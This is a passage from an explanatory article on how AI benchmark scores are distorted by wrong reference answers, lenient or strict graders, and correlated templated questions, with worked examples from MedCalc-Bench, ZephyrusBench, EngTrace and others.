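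The misspelled label affects the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which adds up points for a patient's chronic diseases. The extracted values are stored under labels such as "liver_disease", but the script looks for "liver_diease", finds no value, and adds no points for liver disease. Suppose a patient has severe liver disease, worth three points, and other conditions worth four. The correct score is 7, but the script returns 4. Answers must match the script's score exactly, so a model that answers 7 gets no credit.

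Unlike the missing brackets in the tax template, this fault leaves many reference answers correct. The script gives the right score for every patient without liver disease, so a reviewer who tested it on one of them would not notice the fault. It also produces no error message. In the script for APACHE-II, a score for the severity of illness in intensive care, a similar mismatch between two labels keeps the script from adding the points for chronic poor health.

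Some of the 20 entries update a rule or make a disputable change rather than fix a plain mistake. One replaces an older version of a liver score with a newer one, and another updates an opioid conversion to match 2022 guidance. A third raises a blood-urea threshold in a pneumonia score from 19 to 20 milligrams per decilitre. The original rule sets the limit at 7 millimoles of urea per litre, which is about 19.6 milligrams per decilitre, so both 19 and 20 are roundings and the correction is open to dispute.

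Krohn-Grimberghe worked alone over four weekends, using several language models to help review the code, and did not count how many reference answers the errors changed. A partial count comes from an experiment that supplied the calculators' rules in the prompt. After a second, stronger model retried the failures, 58 answers were still marked wrong. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 19 of these to the reference answers or the evaluation, including ten caused by the APACHE-II mismatch. This classification relied partly on the second model's assessment of its own answers.

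### Which version each audit describes

The two audits cover different releases, so their findings can't simply be added together.

| Release | Test instances | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, 2024 | 1,047 | Ye and colleagues, for the audit and the training experiment |
| Version 1.2, November 2025 | 1,100 | Ye and colleagues, for comparison |
| MedCalc-Bench Verified, from December 2025 | 1,100 | Krohn-Grimberghe |

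Ye and colleagues estimate that version 1.2 replaced about 70 percent of the original test instances and annotations. The 27 percent figure therefore applies to version 1.0 and is weak evidence of the error rate in later releases. Krohn-Grimberghe found these errors while working with the "Verified" release, so that name does not guarantee correct code.

A score can depend more on the benchmark release than on the model. Ye and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both numbered versions with the same settings, and it scored 62.6 percent on version 1.0 and 80.5 percent on version 1.2. Anthropic had published a score of 54.4 percent without naming the version, and the researchers infer from their own runs that Anthropic probably used version 1.0.

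### Answers computed from data

A data-backed template can produce a wrong answer because of its data, even when the program is faithful and the question is clear. ZephyrusBench, by Varambally and colleagues, uses weather data with one value for every 1.5 degrees of latitude and longitude, at six-hour intervals. At the equator, 1.5 degrees is about 167 kilometres. The reference answer to a question about a city's highest temperature on a given day is therefore the highest of four values for an area much larger than the city, and a thermometer in the city centre may well have shown a higher temperature on a hot afternoon. The reference answer is correct for the dataset, so the question is fair if it names the dataset and its resolution. If it mentions only the city, a model that consulted the local weather station could be marked wrong even though it used better evidence.

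Averages over grid data also need to be weighted by area, because cells on a latitude-longitude grid shrink towards the poles. A cell at 60 degrees north covers half the area of one at the equator. If the equatorial cell is at 30 °C and the northern one is at 0 °C, a plain average gives 15 °C, while an area-weighted average gives (30 × 1 + 0 × 0.5) / 1.5 = 20 °C. The tools that Varambally and colleagues provide include area-weighted maps for this reason. A programmer who forgot the weights would get reproducible and believable numbers that were wrong for large regions.

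Missing values cause similar trouble. If four readings are 10, 12, missing and 20, a program that skips the gap reports an average of 14, and one that stores gaps as zeros reports 10.5. Databases and programming libraries have different defaults, so a model can write sensible code and still produce an answer that differs from the reference. The template should therefore specify how to handle missing values.

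Missing records can make a reference answer wrong, and they are harder to notice than missing readings. Varambally and colleagues write questions about extreme weather by matching weather data to EM-DAT, an international disaster database, by date and place. A storm over open sea or empty land may never enter such a database because it harmed nobody. The reference answer will then be that no extreme event took place, even if the atmospheric data show a violent storm.

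Measurement error matters most near a threshold. Each ERA5 value is an estimate that combines observations with a weather model. If the estimated average for a region is 30.1 °C and could be off by half a degree, the true average may not have exceeded 30 °C, but the program will still output "yes". For threshold questions like those in ZephyrusBench, a cautious designer would discard instances where the value is closer to the threshold than the likely error, much as EngTrace discarded values exactly between two roundings.

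### Answers worked out by hand

Experts who derive answers themselves make mistakes too. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems and their answers from theoretical physicists. Many contributors wrote problems by changing the parameters of a calculation they had already published. For one problem about black holes, a physicist redid a calculation for a five-dimensional spacetime in four dimensions and solved the resulting equations numerically, which took about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 answers right. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues discovered that two questions had not fully specified their conventions, and they widened the answer key to accept the conventions the models had chosen. They warn that other ambiguities may remain undetected.

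In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review six physics benchmarks. One of them, CMT-Benchmark, contains 50 expert-written problems on the theory of solids and other condensed matter. The reviewers repaired 29 of the problems and dropped one. Some repairs corrected an answer, and others added a missing assumption or boundary condition. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent. The grader was the same before and after, so the increase came from the repaired questions and answers.

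A mistake in a physicist's derivation affects one problem, but a mistake in a ground-truth program can produce wrong answers for every instance of a template, or for every instance that uses the faulty part of the code. A templated benchmark can therefore have thousands of wrong answers caused by very few mistakes, though correcting a single line fixes all the answers it affected. Some hand-derived answer keys may have more separate mistakes and take longer to fix.

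The way reviewers look for errors can also bias the result. For four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. This is an efficient way to find bad reference answers, but if the model's answer matches an incorrect reference answer, the model gets credit and nobody checks the question. These corrections mostly raise scores, and the corrected score may be somewhat too high.

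Adding a random sample avoids this. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) had language models write multiple-choice questions from textbooks, working out each solution before writing the question. An expert in each field then solved a random tenth of the questions, plus a sample of those that at least one of two strong models had missed. In the random samples, the experts found errors in 3 percent of the machine-learning answers and none in the two finance sets. Islam and colleagues compare these rates with published error rates of 5 percent for GSM8K and 6.5 percent for MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. A sample of 60 questions with no errors is still compatible with a true error rate of about 5 percent. The review took about 24 minutes per question, which is little time for a benchmark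 that others will use for years.

### Safeguards for the code

The easiest test is to run the program on a worked example from a textbook, guideline or original paper. One such example would have exposed the missing brackets in the tax template, but would have caught the Charlson error only if the patient had liver disease. Programs with branches therefore need at least one test for each branch, which for a comorbidity index means one patient for each disease. They also need tests at the boundaries, since the error in the bleeding score affects only patients whose blood urea nitrogen is exactly 70. It also helps if the program stops with an error when it can't find a label, instead of treating the value as zero.

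A second safeguard is to have someone else rewrite the program from the original source and compare the two outputs. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* reports a similar comparison, although its aim was to build a calculation system, not to audit one. GPT-5.5 looked up the rules for all 55 calculators and wrote new code from them. When given the annotated values, the new code matched the reference answer in 94.9 percent of 1,100 cases. Someone would have to examine each of the roughly 56 mismatches to find out which program was wrong.

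In one of them, both programs gave inaccurate answers. The task was to convert 162.935 milligrams of hydrocortisone into the equivalent dose of dexamethasone. The new code searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Since the longer word contains the shorter one, the code used the rate for cortisone and returned 4.89 milligrams. The reference answer is 6.029 milligrams, but the usual equivalence of 20 milligrams of hydrocortisone to 0.75 of dexamethasone gives 162.935 × 0.0375 = 6.110. Cutting the factor to 0.037 gives the reference answer, which fits the premature rounding that Krohn-Grimberghe reported for this calculator. The reference answer is only 1.3 percent too low, so a correct response would still pass.

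The second program has to be independent. In the same study, GPT-5.5 revised its code for each calculator for up to four rounds, stopping once the code matched eight randomly chosen reference answers. If those answers were wrong, the revisions could copy the error. The paper also warns that eight random checks may leave whole branches of the code untested, as the hydrocortisone mistake shows.

Neither tests nor a second program can help when a question has no answer. Ye and colleagues recommend keeping such questions and changing their reference answers to "unknown". The instructions should allow this reply, and the grader should give credit for it. In their recomputed set, 7.4 percent of the test answers are "unknown". Deleting these questions would be simpler, but then the benchmark couldn't test whether a model invents an albumin value when the note has none. EHRSQL deliberately includes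 unanswerable questions for the same purpose.

Every correction should come with a new version number and a list of what changed. Ye and colleagues found the release notes for MedCalc-Bench too general to show how its makers had revised the answers or chosen the replacement patient notes. If a release changes only reference answers, researchers can regrade saved responses and measure exactly how much each correction changes the scores. If it also replaces most of the questions, as version 1.2 did, the old and new scores are no longer comparable, because a higher score may come from corrected reference answers, easier questions or both.

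## Deciding whether an answer matches

Even when the reference answer is right, the score depends on how the grader reads the response. Suppose a model answers the tax question with "The tax debt rose by $3,000, so the company paid $27 thousand, or 90 percent of its expense." This matches the reference of 27,000, but a grader that searches for the string "27,000" or takes the last number, 90, would mark it wrong.

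A grader extracts the answer ("$27 thousand"), checks that it has the right form (a single number), and normalises names, notation and units (27,000 dollars). It then compares the result with the reference answer and assigns credit.

*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), a benchmark of the calculations behind radiation treatment and medical imaging, does all of this with code. Models must put their answer and its unit in a marked box. If there is no box, the grader looks for an answer line, then the last equation, then the last number. It gives no credit for a range or a list of alternatives. In ZephyrusBench, a language model (GPT-4.1 mini) extracts the answer. A program checks only the form of the extracted answer, repeats the extraction up to three times if the form is wrong, and then scores the answer.

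Graders must also decide how to count missing answers. In the EngTrace tests, GLM-5.3 returned 99 empty responses because it reached its output limit. Gull and colleagues counted these as wrong, which put it seventh of 11 models. Counting only responses that state an answer would put it first. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90.0 percent on MedPhysBench, or 98.5 percent without the responses that its provider blocked or that broke off early. The 98.5 percent is closer to how well the model calculates, though a user would experience something closer to the 90.0 percent.

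### Two kinds of grading error

A false rejection is a correct answer that the grader marks wrong. A false acceptance is a wrong answer that it marks right. If a model answers a share p of the questions correctly, and the grader rejects a share r of correct answers and accepts a share a of wrong ones, then

observed score = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × a

A grader that rejects 10 percent of right answers (r) and accepts 5 percent of wrong ones (a) gives a score of 85.75 percent to a model that is right 95 percent of the time, and 30.5 percent to one that is right 30 percent of the time. False rejections matter most for strong models, which give few wrong answers for the grader to accept. The real gap of 65 points shrinks to 55.25, because the grader's errors multiply every gap by 1 − r − a. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic checkers, uses the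 same factor to describe how such errors weaken the signal in training.

The formula keeps models in the right order only if r and a are the same for all of them. Often r and a differ because models format their answers differently. For example, a grader that looks for a boxed answer will mark more correct answers wrong for a model that often omits the box.

### How much error to allow

Most graders accept a numerical answer if its error is below some share of the reference answer. Mondorf and colleagues use the rule

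|answer − y| ≤ 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × |y|

where y is the reference answer. For the tax answer of 27,000 this allows an error of about 270, so anything from 26,730 to 27,270 passes. The constant 10⁻⁶ matters only when y is almost zero.

A plausible mistake can produce an answer that falls within the tolerance. A model that ignores the change in taxes payable would answer 30,000, the full expense, and fail under both the 1 percent rule and FinChain's 5 percent rule. But if the tax debt had grown by only 1,000, the right answer would be 29,000, and 30,000 would pass under the 5 percent rule. Of the 23,526 sets of numbers that the template allows, this mistake passes in 14 percent under the 5 percent rule and in 2 percent under the 1 percent rule.

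Xie and colleagues justify their 5 percent tolerance by citing auditing practice, which generally treats smaller misstatements as immaterial to people who rely on a company's accounts. That is a weak reason to accept an inexact answer to a two-step subtraction, where all the inputs are exact and a correct solver has nothing to round.

In medicine, an answer within the allowed error can fall on the wrong side of a diagnostic threshold. According to Krohn-Grimberghe, MedCalc-Bench allows answers from equations to be off by 5 percent but requires scores that add up points to match exactly. One of the equations estimates how much blood the kidneys filter per minute, and a value below 60 for three months or more indicates chronic kidney disease. If the reference answer is 61, a model that answers 58 gets full credit, although a doctor would read the two values differently. The exact-match rule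 is strict, since being one point off on a long severity scale counts the same as being twenty points off.

Nusrat derived the tolerances from the questions. For each type of calculation and level of difficulty, a program randomly changed the decimal inputs of 300 questions by up to 0.05 percent, 20 times each, and recorded the largest change in each answer. The tolerance had to cover 99 percent of these changes plus the rounding of the final answer. The resulting tolerance was 1 percent for most calculations and 0.5 percent for calibrating a treatment beam. Nusrat raised the tolerance from 1 to 2 percent for one type of calculation because solvers have to calculate and round intermediate distances.

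Nusrat then tested the tolerances against 97 mistakes that a physicist could make, such as leaving out a correction. Applying each mistake at every difficulty level where it could occur gave 180 cases, each tested with 500 sets of numbers. When a mistake typically changed the answer by at least twice the tolerance, the grader caught it in 71 to 100 percent of the sets. When the typical change was smaller than the tolerance, the grader caught it in at most 48 percent. In the hardest beam calibrations, the grader never caught the omission of either of two small corrections that the protocol requires.

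These narrow tolerances caught an error that Claude Sonnet 5.5 made repeatedly. In 19 of 20 questions about how long to run a treatment beam, it left out a correction for distance, which made its answers 3.0 to 6.5 percent too high. All 19 answers failed at a tolerance of 1 percent, but a tolerance of 5 percent would have accepted those with the smaller errors.

A tolerance can also be too wide for the spread of the answers. Nusrat looked for the single number that would pass most often if a model gave it for every question. In the hardest beam calibrations, such a number passed 29 percent of the time because the reference answers are close together. In every other group of questions, it passed at most 8 percent of the time.

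### Temperatures, places and values near zero

Relative tolerances suit money better than temperatures, because the error they allow in a temperature depends on the scale. Africa's average surface temperature in the ZephyrusBench example is 303.5 kelvin, so a 5 percent tolerance would allow an error of about 15 degrees. The same temperature is 30.35 °C, and 5 percent of that is about 1.5 degrees.

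Varambally and colleagues avoid this by dividing the error by the variable's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values in the dataset spread around their average. The result is the same in kelvin and in degrees Celsius. An answer is correct if the error is below 0.05 standard deviations. If surface temperature had a standard deviation of 20 kelvin, an answer could be off by almost 1 kelvin. The same limit applies everywhere, so it is relatively generous in the tropics, where temperatures vary little, and relatively strict in Siberia, where they vary more.

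Other kinds of answers have their own rules:

| Answer | Correct if |
|---|---|
| Weather variable | Error is below 0.05 standard deviations |
| Distance, area, coordinate or simulator result | Error is below 5 percent, or below 0.05 if the true value is 0 |
| Time, or yes or no | It matches exactly |
| One place | Its name matches |
| List of places with extreme or unusual weather | Earth Mover's Distance is below 100 km |
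| Written report | Discussion score is above 0.5 |

Zero needs a special rule because a percentage error is undefined when the true value is 0, but the rule makes the tolerance change abruptly near zero. An answer of 0.04 passes if the true value is 0 but fails if it is 0.001, where the answer has to lie between 0.00095 and 0.00105. This can matter when a question is about the effect of a small disturbance in the climate simulator, since the effect may be close to zero. Combining a relative tolerance with an absolute one, as Mondorf and colleagues do, removes the jump if the absolute tolerance suits the quantity. Their absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would be far too small for a temperature change.

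The grader first converts variants of place names, such as "USA", to names on a standard list. It uses a conversion table for countries and approximate spelling matches for continents and seas.

The Earth Mover's Distance penalises a wrong place less if it is close to the right one. If sand were spread evenly over the places in the model's answer, the measure would be the average distance the sand had to travel, by the most efficient plan, to cover the places in the reference answer instead. Suppose the reference answer lists two countries 1,000 km apart, and the smaller has 5 percent of their combined area. If a model names only the larger one, 5 percent of the sand has to move about 1,000 km, so the average over all the sand is 50 km and the answer passes. If the smaller country had 15 percent of the area, the average would be 150 km and the same omission would fail. The measure makes sense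 for weather maps, but an answer can pass even if it misses a storm in a small country next to a large one.

The three report-writing tasks need a language model as judge. The judge checks which of the tested model's claims the official report supports or contradicts, and how many of the report's points the tested model covered. The discussion score combines the two.

### Common traps

Mondorf and colleagues take the last decimal number in the response as the answer. This can wrongly reject a correct answer followed by a remark like "or 90 percent of its expense". To reduce that risk, they show the model five worked examples that end with the answer after a fixed marker. Nusrat tested the grader on four models before settling on the final version, and traced every failure of the three strongest by hand. The benchmark caused four of those failures, three of them because of how the grader read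 the format of answers.

Guessing when an answer can't be extracted can do more harm than giving no credit. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) rescored identical responses to benchmarks that combine text and images. The grader for PMC-VQA, a multiple-choice test on medical images, matches each response to the most similar option, even when it has already extracted a clear answer. Using this matching only where no answer could be extracted raised the score of a model called Pixtral by 9.7 points. Letting it override clear answers lowered a Llama model's score by 21 points and replaced the correct option with a wrong one on 153 of 600 questions. On MathVision, models broke the required format in 54 to 69 percent of responses, but the grader gave no credit for unreadable answers, so no model gained points from guessing, though some of those answers may have been correct.

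EngTrace can allow a larger error when a model rounds its answer to fewer digits. An answer passes if its error is no more than the largest of three amounts: 0.2 percent of the reference answer, one unit in the reference answer's last digit, or one unit in the last digit of the model's answer, with this third amount capped at 1 percent of the reference answer. If the reference answer is 27.38, then 27.4 passes, but 27 fails because it is off by 0.38, which is more than 1 percent.

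Seventeen EngTrace templates also specify how to round, and answers to these must match the reference answer's digits. The grader marked 126 answers from the five strongest models entirely wrong, and 38 of these were within 0.2 percent of the reference answer but had the wrong digits. Requiring a whole number of units is sensible for a purchase order, but these 38 errors reflect difficulty with following instructions more than with engineering.

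**Units.** A grader that compares bare numbers would reject 30.35 °C when the reference answer is 303.5 kelvin, the same temperature. When both values have units, the grader in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) converts them to a common unit, even if their scales have different zero points. Nusrat's grader also rejects incompatible units, and it caught three answers in which strong models gave a radiation dose ten times too large or too small.

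EngTrace is more lenient. Its grader tries common conversion factors such as 1,000 and 60 whatever unit the model wrote, and it ignores minus signs because sign conventions differ. A model that answers 5 newtons instead of 5 kilonewtons therefore passes. This hardly affected the scores. When Gull and colleagues applied stricter rules for units and signs, along with several other changes, no model's score changed by more than 0.008.

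**Several valid formulas.** Doctors use the MELD score to rank patients who need a liver transplant, and its formula has changed. The original formula gives 19 and MELD 3.0 gives 21 for a woman with a bilirubin of 3.0 mg/dL, a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL, a clotting ratio (INR) of 1.5, a sodium of 137 and an albumin of 3.5. An answer from one version would be marked wrong against the other, even with a tolerance of 5 percent. Krohn-Grimberghe lists such version conflicts among the three main reasons models gave wrong answers when they had to recall the formulas themselves.

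The same thing happened in MedPhysBench with questions about how thick a wall must be to block radiation. The questions didn't specify what share of the machine's use to count for radiation scattered by the patient. The reference answers count all of it, while the governing report's examples at the same angle count a quarter. Counting a quarter makes the wall 5 to 28 percent thinner. Nine answers from six models followed the examples and got no credit. In the whole calculation test, the grader marked only nine answers from the four strongest models wrong, and four of those answers followed the report on this point or on another where the benchmark departs from it.

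If a question doesn't name the version and several are legitimate, a benchmark can store several accepted values, as the environmental-science grader does, and compare the answer with the nearest one. Each extra value makes a wrong answer more likely to pass, so this works best with a narrow tolerance.

**Using a language model to extract or judge answers.** A language model can interpret "$27 thousand" without a rule for it. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, matching raw responses to the nearest option on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, inflated the score by 10 points. Having a language model extract the answer first cut the inflation to 0.9 points. But an extractor may correct what it reads. In the cholesterol example from MedCalc-Bench, GPT-4 wrote the right formula and the wrong result, 142. An extractor that redid the sum would return 128, and a format check would not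 catch the change. A simple safeguard is to confirm that the extracted number appears in the response.

Vague instructions about precision are another weakness. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of factual knowledge graded by a language model, replaced a general instruction that numbers must be correct to the last significant figure with an accepted range written into each reference answer.

### How often answer checkers are wrong

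Most measurements of checker errors come from mathematics, because developers use the same programs to reward models during training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on responses from one reasoning model, using GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was equivalent to the reference. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, at least 99 percent of the mathematics answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average the checkers accepted only 86 to 93 percent of the correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted 35 to 58 percent of the correct answers.

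Two other studies looked for false rejections. *TinyV* (2025) used two language models to recheck about 226,000 answers to mathematics problems after a rule-based checker had rejected them, and 38.5 percent were correct. The false rejection rate can't be calculated from this figure alone, because it also depends on how many correct answers the checker accepted. The main cause of the false rejections was differences in language, for example when an answer or its reference contained words. *General-Reasoner* (2025) tested checkers on 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A rule-based checker accepted 22.2 percent of them, and a language model trained as a checker accepted 78.7 percent. The trained checker helped most in fields such as physics and engineering, where answers take many forms. The test could not reveal false acceptances, because it included only answers that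 Gemini had accepted.

Small changes to a checker's settings can matter as much as the choice of program. In *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), Gupta and Joshi tested four configurations of rule-based checkers on 4,990 reference answers from mathematics datasets and 2,000 synthetic ones. The configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Two settings of the same software library disagreed on half of these answers. One configuration allowed a relative error of only 0.01 percent, but it would still accept 10,001 on a counting question whose correct answer is 10,000.

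Language models used as checkers tend to accept more wrong answers than rule-based checkers do. Gupta and Joshi report that, on 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. Some model judges even approved a response that contained only a colon. But one specialised checker accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong answers, though it rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones.

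Grading should be more accurate on templated benchmarks than the science figures suggest, because most of their answers are single numbers. Gull and colleagues had 15 engineers judge 300 responses to 60 EngTrace questions as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The grader's verdict matched theirs on 93.0 percent of responses. It matched on every response with a single numerical answer, and least often on answers with several parts. The experts later reviewed the grader's verdicts on the models under test. They agreed with "correct" verdicts in 160 of 166 reviews, but with "incorrect" verdicts in only 75 of 86. EngTrace gives half credit when only some parts match, but in half of the 36 reviews of these verdicts, the experts considered the answer fully correct.

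### Grading the working

A grader that checks only the final number scores a solution with a slip in the last line the same as one that was wrong from the start. FinChain and EngTrace therefore also compare each solution's intermediate steps with those that the ground-truth program records.

FinChain's method, ChainEval, splits the response into steps at phrases such as "Step 1" and compares each step with every reference step. A language model turns both texts into lists of numbers whose similarity indicates how close their meanings are, and a program checks whether the steps' results agree within 5 percent. If the results don't agree, the pair scores zero. ChainEval then finds the best way to line up the two sequences without changing their order. The quality of this alignment makes up 90 percent of the score and the final answer 10 percent. Xie and colleagues chose these weights because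 they fitted experts' ratings best.

The tax question shows how this method treats a valid alternative. The reference solution first finds the change in taxes payable, 3,000, and then subtracts it from the expense. Suppose a matching step has a text similarity of 0.8, and each pair of steps has a penalty of one minus its score.

| Model's working | Alignment | Final answer | ChainEval |
|---|---|---|---|
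| 9,000 − 6,000 = 3,000, then 30,000 − 3,000 = 27,000 | 0.8 | Correct | 0.82 |
| 30,000 + 6,000 = 36,000, then 36,000 − 9,000 = 27,000 | 0.4 | Correct | 0.46 |
| 9,000 − 6,000 = 3,000, then 30,000 + 3,000 = 33,000 | 0.4 | Wrong | 0.36 |

The alternative in the second row is sound, but it scores closer to the wrong answer than to the standard solution. Even the standard solution loses points because its wording differs from the reference. This helps explain why no model in Xie and colleagues' main test scored above 68 percent on ChainEval, although most of the leading models got over 80 percent of the final answers right.

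Xie and colleagues acknowledge that formatting also affects the score. In their test, DeepSeek-R1 got 29 percent of final answers right, compared with 84 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1. R1 writes long chains of reasoning, and the test cut responses off at 4,096 tokens (word fragments), so much of the gap may come from that limit or from how steps were extracted.

Arabov loosened the method for RusFinChain. Steps may come in a different order, and a step whose result is slightly off gets partial credit, about 0.95 for an error of 5 percent and 0.61 for 15 percent. The new scores correlate somewhat better with final-answer correctness, at 0.48 compared with 0.38 to 0.46 for the original. Correlation with final-answer correctness is a strange test for a measure of working, because a measure that copied the final-answer score would correlate perfectly. FinChain's own validation has a similar problem.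 Experts rated the reasoning and the final answers of 100 responses, and the two ratings had a correlation above 0.94, so they can hardly show whether ChainEval measures anything beyond correctness.

EngTrace checks a response for milestones, which are the intermediate and final values that appear in the reference solution but not in the question. A response reaches a milestone if it states a value within 0.5 percent of it, allowing for units. The wording and order of the steps don't matter. A language model then judges the milestones that this search misses, which are 11 to 24 percent of the total depending on the model under test. It decides whether the response reached the value in another form, used a method that didn't need it, or left it out. Measured against experts' labels, the search alone had an F1 score of 0.926, where 1 means no false or missed milestones, and adding the judge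 raised it to 0.958.

A valid alternative derivation still loses points for skipping milestones, even those the judge marks as unnecessary. Gull and colleagues chose this rule because the judge was too lenient, excusing a quarter of the values that responses had failed to state. They print a correct derivation that bypasses two of three milestones and scores 1/3. Experts who reviewed the judge's "missing" rulings found in a third of their readings that the response's method did not need the value. The penalty can affect comparisons between models. Claude Sonnet 5 reached more milestones than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash when the grader used only the numerical search, but the difference disappeared once Gull and colleagues excluded the unnecessary ones.

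EngTrace's program checks arithmetic without using the reference solution. It recalculates every calculation it can read in a response, using the numbers the model wrote. If a model writes 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.95300, the program flags it, because the result is 0.95263. Experts confirmed 171 of 189 flags. But the program can't detect a wrong principle. Gull and colleagues took 60 sound solutions and misstated a rule or formula in each without changing any number. The arithmetic check and the milestone search missed all 60, and each of four language models caught at most about a third.

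## How much a larger number of questions adds

Once a benchmark's templates, programs and grader work, a computer can produce another thousand questions in seconds, and the only further work is running models on them. Each new template, however, needs an expert to write it, code to compute its answers and more experts to check both. EngTrace's templates, for instance, went through six rounds of expert review. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions about repairing industrial equipment from 118 rules that engineers had refined over several years. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports an estimated cost of 2 million dollars for 510 expert-labelled legal contracts.

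Benchmarks therefore tend to grow by adding instances. The more alike a model's results are on instances of the same template, the less this improves the precision of its score.

### Intraclass correlation

All instances of the tax question depend on the same accounting rule, so a model will tend to solve most of them or fail most of them. The second instance therefore adds less information than the first. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly results on instances of the same question are correlated.

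Suppose a model gets 80 percent of a benchmark's questions right. If each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.8, and subtracting it leaves 0.2 for a right answer and −0.8 for a wrong one. For two instances of the same template, the product of these values is 0.04 if both answers are right, 0.64 if both are wrong and −0.16 if they differ.

If the two results are unrelated, both are right in 64 percent of pairs, both are wrong in 4 percent, and they differ in 32 percent. The average product is then 0.64 × 0.04 + 0.04 × 0.64 − 0.32 × 0.16 = 0. If the two results always agree, the average product is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, which is also the variance of a single result. Dividing the average product by this variance gives ρ, so ρ is 0 when the results are unrelated and 1 when they always agree.

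With ρ = 0.3, a model that has solved one instance of a template has an 86 percent chance of solving another, compared with 56 percent if it failed the first.

### The design effect

Take a benchmark with k templates and m instances of each, so n = k × m questions. Call the variance of a single result σ². The variance of the average score follows in four steps:

1. The m results from one template contribute a variance of σ² each, or mσ² together.
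2. Each result also forms a pair with the m − 1 others, and each of these m(m − 1) pairings adds ρσ². The variance of the template's total is therefore mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², or mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].
3. If the templates are independent of one another, their variances add up to nσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].
4. The average score is the total divided by n, so its variance is the total's variance divided by n², or (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

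If the n questions were unrelated, the variance would be σ²/n. The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect, which statisticians use when a survey includes several people from the same household or village. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated questions that would be equally informative.

With ρ = 0.3 and an accuracy of 80 percent, the results are:

| Templates | Instances of each | Questions | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error |
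|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.7 | 270 | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 15.7 | 318 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 30.7 | 326 | 2.2 points |
| 200 | 25 | 5,000 | 8.2 | 610 | 1.6 points |

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one. Treating the 5,000 questions from 100 templates as unrelated gives a standard error of √(0.16/5,000), or about 0.6 points, and a 95 percent interval from 78.9 to 81.1. The correct standard error is 2.2 points, which gives an interval four times as wide, from 75.6 to 84.4.

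Doubling the instances from 5,000 to 10,000 adds the equivalent of about seven independent questions, while spreading the original 5,000 over twice as many templates adds almost 300. The effective sample size stays below k/ρ, where k is the number of templates and ρ is the correlation between results on questions from the same template, no matter how many instances a computer generates. For 100 templates, that limit is 333. Halving the standard error from 2.2 to 1.1 points would take about 400 templates.

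Asking a model the same question repeatedly also adds limited information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models judged each item ten times, and on one benchmark the ten judgements provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

### Clustered standard errors

In practice nobody knows ρ in advance, and templates often have unequal numbers of instances. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a formula that avoids both problems:

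clustered SE² = simple SE² + (sum of products) / n²

The products described above are now calculated from the model's actual results for every pair within a group. If results within groups tend to agree, the sum of these products is positive and the standard error grows.

Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has several questions about each passage of text, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth. MGSM, the closest of the three to a templated benchmark, has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Its standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, a ratio of 1.88. Squaring the ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, which implies a ρ of 0.28, close to the value assumed in the table.

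The clustered standard error is reliable only when a benchmark has a fair number of templates. If a benchmark had 5,000 instances of a single template, the clustered standard error would be exactly zero, because the deviations from the template's average sum to zero. With a handful of templates, it is still too small on average, because a few templates seldom cover the full range of difficulty.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the formula on simulated results from models whose true accuracy they had set. On tests of up to 100 grouped questions, neither simple nor clustered intervals contained the true accuracy as often as they should have. Only intervals from a Bayesian method did. This method gives each group its own accuracy, assumes that these accuracies vary around an overall value, and calculates which overall values fit the results. The simulations used small tests, so they don't directly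 show what happens with thousands of instances from a few templates.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of having few templates, using real answers from a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, to questions from 250 GSM-Symbolic templates. Qiu drew many tests of 100 questions each, varying only the number of templates, and checked how often the tests' 95 percent intervals contained the model's score on the whole pool.

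| Templates × instances | Spread of scores (standard deviation) | Simple intervals that contain the pool score | Intervals from resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

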